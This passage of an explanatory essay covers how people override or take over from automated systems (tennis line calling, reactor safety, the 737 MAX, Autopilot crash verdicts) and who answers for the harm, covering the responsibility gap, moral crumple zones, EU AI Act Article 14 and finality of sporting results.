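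A veto window guards against a different error, the machine's false alarms. Consider again a phone that calls the emergency services after a countdown. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 alarms are false, and that owners cancel 95% of the false alarms and 1% of the real ones. The window then prevents 855 needless calls and one real call. But people who have cancelled many false alarms may start to cancel without thinking. If they cancel 10% of the real alarms, the window prevents ten real calls, or one for about every 86 needless calls. The countdown also delays every call that does go out.

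A veto would not have helped at Three Mile Island, because the operators would probably have used it to stop the emergency pumps. A one-way override, which lets a person start the safe action but not stop it, would guard against that error. A factory's emergency stop button works this way. Anyone nearby can press it, but releasing it doesn't restart the machine, which needs a separate command. British nuclear inspectors expect reactor safety systems to work similarly while the danger continues.

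With a one-way override, nobody can stop an action that the machine should never have started. Having no way to stop the machine would have been fatal for the crews of the 737 MAX, whose software pushed the nose down in response to a false reading. The design suits actions that do little harm if they continue for too long.

Emergency cooling is closer to the safe end, although the operators' worry about overfilling had some basis. After the accident, US regulators told operators of similar plants not to reduce the emergency flow until they had met certain conditions, such as cooling water at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point at the current pressure. Operators could still stop the pumps, but they first needed evidence about the water in the reactor. This seems better than letting them stop the pumps at will or not at all, though it works only if engineers know in advance which measurement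 proves that the danger has passed, and if the sensor is accurate.

### When silence can mean two things

None of these overrides helps if nobody knows that the machine has failed. Tennis players treat silence as "in", so they can't tell a dead system from one that is judging every ball in. Railway engineers avoided this problem long ago by running an electric current through the rails. A train on the track diverts the current, which turns the signal red, and a broken wire or a power failure turns it red too.

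The International Cricket Council's playing conditions, *Decision Review System (DRS) and Third Umpire Protocol*, provide for a white light that stays on while the third umpire, who studies the replays, can't respond. The umpires on the field then know that reviews are unavailable and make the decision themselves. A tennis court could instead have a light that stays on while the tracking works and goes out when it stops. This gives stronger protection, since a power cut might also disable a light that comes on only when something fails.

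Systems designed to treat a missing signal as a failure sometimes stop needlessly. A broken wire can delay trains all morning, just as the power cut at Roehampton delayed sixteen matches. Railways accept these delays because the alternative could be a collision. In tennis, it's enough for the umpire to know that the system has failed, because someone can then make the call.

There also has to be a rule for a point during which the machine has already failed. Replaying the point disadvantages the player who should have won it, even though a replay seems neutral. Suppose a server who wins 60% of points has a game point, and losing it would take the game to deuce. Before the point is played, her chance of winning the game is about 88%. If her opponent's shot was out and the umpire orders a replay, her chance falls from 100% to 88%. If he calls the shot out when it was in, she unfairly gains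 about the same 12 percentage points, assuming she would have won the rally as often as she wins a new point.

If both errors are equally bad, the umpire should make the call whenever he thinks the ball was more likely out than in. Open Court's account of the rules on the ATP Tour, the main men's circuit, describes a stricter test, in which the umpire must replay the point unless he is completely sure. That protects umpires from accusations of favouritism, such as Pavlyuchenkova's about her British opponent, but it sometimes makes them replay a point when they have a good idea who won it.

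### The official who takes over

A person who takes over from a failed machine needs information, practice and a rule that permits the call. In each of three recent tennis matches, one of these was missing.

In Montreal in August 2024, the umpire learned over his walkie-talkie that a return by Frances Tiafoe's opponent had landed out, but the rules required him to replay the point because play had continued. Tiafoe then served a double fault and eventually lost the set. A week later the ATP changed the rule, so that if the official who reviews the footage finds during a rally that an earlier ball was out, that finding stands.

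In Cincinnati, just before the change, an umpire admitted to Fritz that he had thought a ball was out but hadn't called it, though he could have done so at once. Several umpires have told Open Court that they no longer watch the lines ready to intervene, because electronic calling almost never gives them a reason to. An umpire has to overrule a missed call within a second or so, and those who haven't done it for months will probably hesitate, even if they know the rule.

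At Wimbledon, the rules seem to have allowed Helwerth to make the call himself, and he seems to have had at least some practice, since Bolton said he had made the calls on the two previous points. But nobody had told him that the system was off. If he had known, he would have had good reason to watch that baseline instead of waiting for an automated call.

Cricket makes all three easier to provide. In a player review, the on-field umpire has already made a decision, so umpires stay in practice and there is a decision to fall back on. If the technology fails, the third umpire must tell the on-field umpire and pass on whatever the available replays show, and ICC's protocol leaves the decision to the on-field umpire. ECB's *DRS 2026* (2026), the version for the English game, has a similar fallback. Challenge systems share this advantage over full automation, though they correct fewer errors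 while the machine is working. Tennis Canada uses one for its junior championships, and its *ELC Procedures for Players Junior Nationals* states that the system "does not replace officiating judgment".

A fully automated tournament could also keep its umpires in practice by having them call the lines without the machine in some early matches and comparing their calls with the tracking afterwards. Wimbledon had about 80 former line judges working as match assistants in 2025, two on each court, and could have had them call the lines whenever the tracking failed. They couldn't have covered every line, but two of them and an umpire would probably have been enough to finish a set while somebody restored the power.

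## Who answers for the outcome

When operators at Wimbledon switched off the line calling by mistake in 2025, the All England Club first blamed human error. But the club had also chosen a system that someone could switch off in the middle of a match.

The human-decides view often starts from the claim that someone must answer for an act that harms people, and that only a person can. Even if that is true, the person could be the operator, the engineer who set the threshold or the manager who bought the machine. Some philosophers think that for certain machines, there may be no one who can answer for the harm.

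### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made this argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). It concerns machines that learn, and goes roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns from experience can come to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or control.
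3. Some of this behaviour will do harm.
4. Therefore, nobody will be responsible for some of the harm that machines do.

The argument applies to a driverless car with a learned detector but not to an ordinary reactor trip, because engineers chose the trip's limit and know what it will do. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) say the gap arises because developers can't guarantee how a learned component will behave or specify precisely the conditions it will meet.

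Ryan and colleagues distinguish four kinds of responsibility. Role responsibility covers the duties of a job, causal responsibility means having helped to bring something about, legal responsibility means having to pay or face punishment, and moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame. An employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake without having caused it. Legislators can also make manufacturers legally responsible for defective products whether or not anyone was careless, so that a victim's family can get compensation even if nobody is morally responsible. A new EU directive extends this rule to software, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

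The main reply to Matthias is that premise 1 is too strict. Suppose a carmaker's tests suggest its detector misses one pedestrian in 100,000, and its cars will meet 50 million pedestrians a year. The company can't predict which pedestrians they will miss, but it can expect about 500 misses a year. If it sells the cars anyway, it must answer for that decision. If its tests were too poor to produce a figure, the decision is even harder to defend. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that a responsibility gap isn't inevitable, because people decide how to assign responsibility for the machines they build.

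This reply moves responsibility to the people who design and deploy the machine, but it doesn't make them blameworthy for everything. Ryan and colleagues point out that it may be unfair to blame developers who took all reasonable care. The same is true of a garage that properly inspected a brake that later snapped. But engineers don't yet agree on what reasonable care is for learned models, so it is hard to say who took it.

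There may also be too many candidates for blame, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. One organisation collects the training data, another writes the software library, a third trains the model and a fourth uses it, and each can say that its part was small. Ryan and colleagues propose that companies write down who is responsible for each safety task. They could then find tasks that belong to two people, or to no one, and fix the problem before an accident happens.

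Munch, a philosopher Ryan and colleagues discuss, sees an advantage in the responsibility gap because it spares individuals unfair blame and the burden of hard decisions. Ryan and colleagues disagree, arguing that unclear responsibilities expose people to unfair blame. They seem right about safety-critical work. Somebody has to repair the fault, and engineers are more likely to do it if they know in advance that it is their job.

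### Blaming the nearest person

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for an accident tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. She named the pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include Three Mile Island, where the operators had misleading gauges, and an Air France airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

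An Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, and its safety driver was later charged with negligent homicide. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. A county prosecutor had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber.

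Elish's idea is that the operator had little control but took most of the blame. The claim about blame fits the criminal case well, since nobody else was convicted. The claim about control fits less well, because the driver had a brake pedal and her job was to watch the road. She was streaming a television show instead, which would have been dangerous in any car, and investigators thought that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

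But Uber had put her alone in the car and rarely checked on its drivers, which made such lapses more likely. She was at fault, and she also took some of the blame that belonged to the company.

One way to separate the driver's fault from the fault in the arrangement is to ask whether most competent people in the same seat would also have hit the pedestrian. If so, the fault is mainly in the arrangement. Very few safety drivers would have watched television, but research on monitoring suggests many would have been looking away from the road by the seventy-fourth lap. The plea also meant that no jury heard these arguments.

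Criminal trials are badly suited to dividing responsibility, because the court has to decide whether a particular defendant committed a crime and doesn't have to decide how much of the harm others caused. A company can also be much harder to convict than a driver. The driver's failure lasts a few seconds and may be recorded by a camera, while the company's may consist of many reasonable-looking decisions by different managers.

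### How juries have divided the fault

Civil courts can divide fault by percentage. In the United States, three trials over crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, have produced these verdicts:

| Crash | Verdict | Main question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 2019 | April 2023 | Whether Autopilot steered the car into the centre of the road | Tesla not at fault |
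| Southern California freeway, 2019 | October 2023 | Whether a manufacturing defect affected the steering | Tesla not at fault |
| Key Largo, Florida, 2019 | August 2025 | Whether the design and warnings were defective | Driver 67%, Tesla 33% |

The driver in the first case suffered facial injuries and claimed negligence and fraud (Nayak and Schneider, 2023). In the second, Tesla argued that the driver had been drinking and that there was no evidence he had switched Autopilot on (Fortune, 2023). According to InsideEVs' *Tesla Wins First U.S. Jury Trial Involving Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the jurors had to consider only a manufacturing defect in the steering. They therefore did not decide whether Autopilot's design encourages drivers to stop paying attention.

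That question was central to the Florida case. The driver had dropped his phone and was looking for it when his car ran a stop sign at about 100 km/h and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the main arguments against Tesla were that it let drivers use Autopilot on roads the system wasn't meant for and did too little to keep them attentive.

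Several business groups support Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out their case. They say that the driver was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They also object to a third alleged defect, the lack of automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane, because such braking would cause more false alarms and might lead to rear-end collisions. Engineers face the same trade-off when they set a braking threshold, but a jury judges it after a crash, when it can see the one victim but not the drivers whom needless braking might have hurt.

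That objection is weaker against the other two alleged defects. Software that switches Autopilot off on unsuitable roads, or a camera that checks where the driver is looking, doesn't make the car brake for hazards that aren't there. Florida law allows a jury to consider whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, judged by what engineers knew when the company made the car. The risk that a driver will reach for a dropped phone is easy to foresee.

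Only a small part of what Tesla has to pay depends on its share of the fault. Judging by its awards, the jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, and Tesla owes 33% of that, or $42.6 million. The other $200 million is punitive damages, which the jury set to punish the company's conduct and didn't reduce to match Tesla's share of the fault.

The outcome also depends on who was hurt. Marquette Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing. Suppose ten crashes each cause a $10 million loss, with fault divided as in Florida, and the victim is the driver in nine of them and a bystander in one. Leaving out punitive damages, the company would pay $3.3 million, although its share of the total loss would be $33 million. It would have much less financial reason to fix the design than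 its share of fault suggests.

In February 2026, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. Tesla argues that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side replies that the driver was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Three state attorneys general want the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million. The appeal was still undecided in the autumn of 2026.

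Tesla has settled other cases before a verdict. It settled two Californian suits within weeks of losing in Florida (FreightWaves, *Tesla settles two California Autopilot suits after recent Florida loss*), and another over a fatal crash in 2023 that had led to a defect investigation (Claims Journal, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*, 2026). According to Electrek, it also settled a case in which the judge had found the name "Autopilot" itself "plausibly misleading". Settlements compensate families but don't establish who was at fault, so the public record of how jurors divide fault for crashes that hurt a bystander consists largely of one verdict, which an appeal court may reverse.

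### Matching responsibility to control

One way to judge such verdicts is by the rule that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from earlier work by Flemisch and others. The driver in Florida meets both conditions, because he had the wheel and the pedals and could have looked at the road. Tesla couldn't have steered the car that evening, but it had years to restrict where Autopilot worked or to monitor drivers more closely.

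If either the driver or Tesla had acted differently, Benavides Leon might still be alive. Both can therefore be fully responsible morally, even though a court has to divide the damages into percentages that add up to 100. A manager who takes "33%" to mean that the problem was mostly someone else's has misunderstood the figure.

The rule limits each person's responsibility but doesn't assign the rest to anyone. If a court decides that a driver bears none of the blame because they had only half a second to react, that protects the driver from becoming a moral crumple zone, but it leaves a responsibility gap unless the law also makes someone else responsible. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, is meant to protect the driver and close the gap. While an authorised self-driving feature is in control, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for how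 the car drives, and the company behind the feature has to answer to the regulator. The person becomes responsible again some time after the car asks them to take over. The length of that period matters a great deal because some drivers take much longer than others to resume control.

### What Article 14 requires

Unlike the liability cases, the EU's AI Act sets duties before anything goes wrong. Article 14 requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The oversight must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting. The article's fourth paragraph lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

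| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | Why it may be difficult |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The 737 MAX pilots couldn't recognise software they had never heard of |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Teaching students about it reduced only one of the two kinds of error |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | A learned model may give a score without usable reasons |
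| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Some actions are over before anyone can reverse them |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | An aircraft in flight can't safely halt |

A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to give this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

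Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. A machine at level 6 or 7 on the ten-level scale could comply if a person understood it and could override or stop it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing and border control.

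Few of the systems in sport, transport and industry fall under Article 14. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that only follow rules written by people. That leaves out conventional reactor trips and train protection, and almost certainly the 737 MAX's software. Cars, aircraft and trains remain under their own safety laws, though the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The Act exempts military systems, and its list of high-risk uses doesn't include sports officiating.

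The Act could cover a learned model that protects pressure equipment or forms part of the safety system for a gas, water or electricity supply. It clearly covers software that scores job interviews. So Article 14 may have the most effect where an overseer has hours to think, and rather little where the overseer has only a few seconds.

The duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. An amending law came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

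### Can oversight rules make things worse?

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks that rules of this general kind may do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee software used by governments. He made two criticisms:

1. People can't do what the policies ask of them. The evidence suggests that they often fail to recognise wrong advice, and that when they do override an algorithm they may make the result less accurate.
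2. The policies therefore give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed system on the grounds that an official will check it, and then blame the official when it fails.

The second criticism is that laws requiring human oversight create what Elish calls a crumple zone, in which the human overseer takes the blame for the system's failures. Green proposes that an agency should first have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and that the agency's plan for human oversight works in practice. Under this proposal, the public could review the evidence before the agency goes ahead.

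One reply is that Green's first criticism shows only that bad oversight fails. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that overseers can be effective if they have the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. An employer could check most of these before assigning the job. A tired reviewer with 20 seconds per case, however senior, would lack the knowledge and probably the self-control.

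Johann Laux, another legal scholar, accepts in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) that overseers are unreliable, and proposes institutions that don't depend on trusting them. He also distinguishes decisions that can't take effect without a person from those a person only corrects afterwards. Green's objection seems strongest against the first kind, because a person who has to sign every decision looks like a safeguard even when they sign everything. Checking a sample of decisions afterwards doesn't give each one the same appearance of approval.

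Weak oversight can also have some value, because even an inattentive reviewer may reveal a repeated fault. An agency could defend the reviewer as a way of finding faults, but it would be dishonest to tell the people affected that a human had checked their cases.

It is hard to test whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems, because nobody knows which systems agencies would have rejected without those rules. But Green's remedy has a good precedent in process safety, where plant owners need evidence before they can rely heavily on an operator's response. Article 14 would be much stronger if companies had to provide similar evidence about their overseers.

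### Why sport needs a last word

The question of who decides is simpler in sport, because the rulebooks name someone. Football's Laws of the Game make the referee's decisions on the facts of play final, including whether a team scored and who won. In athletics, teams generally have 30 minutes to protest against a result after it is announced. The Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears disputes from many sports, normally reviews officials' decisions on the field only if there is evidence of bad faith, such as a bribe.

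The court applied this principle after the men's all-around gymnastics final at the 2004 Olympics. Judges had given South Korea's Yang Tae-young a starting value 0.1 points too low on the parallel bars, and he finished third, 0.049 behind the winner. The sport's federation admitted the error, but the court let the result stand. Yang still had one exercise left after the mistake, and nobody could know how he or his rivals would have done if the scores had been right.

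For the same reason, a result stands even when a machine got a decision wrong. In June 2020, Aston Villa's goalkeeper carried the ball over his own line in a match against Sheffield United, but players and a goalpost blocked the goal-line system's cameras, and the referee got no signal. Hawk-Eye, which made the system, apologised and said this had never happened before in more than 9,000 matches. The 0–0 result stood. Villa avoided relegation by one point, and if the goal had counted and nothing else had changed, Bournemouth would have stayed up instead.

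That did Bournemouth serious harm, but reopening the result would have created other problems. Both teams had played most of the match at the wrong score, and would have taken different risks if Sheffield United had been leading. Clubs also need to know the result before they can prepare for the next match. If results stayed open for months, losing teams would have a strong reason to search the recordings for a mistake, and they would nearly always find one.

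Unlike a sporting dispute, an accident inquiry doesn't need a quick, final answer, because no next round is waiting on the result and speed can't help the people who died. Under the International Civil Aviation Organization's rules, the purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and a state must reopen an investigation if significant new evidence appears. A wrong conclusion about why an aircraft crashed can lead to another fatal crash, so investigators should keep the question open for as long as there is something to learn.

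Sports organisations can keep a result final and still investigate errors. The NBA publishes reviews of its referees' calls in the last two minutes of close games and lists the mistakes without changing the score. A league could do the same for its machines by publishing each known failure, its cause and the name of whoever is responsible for fixing it.
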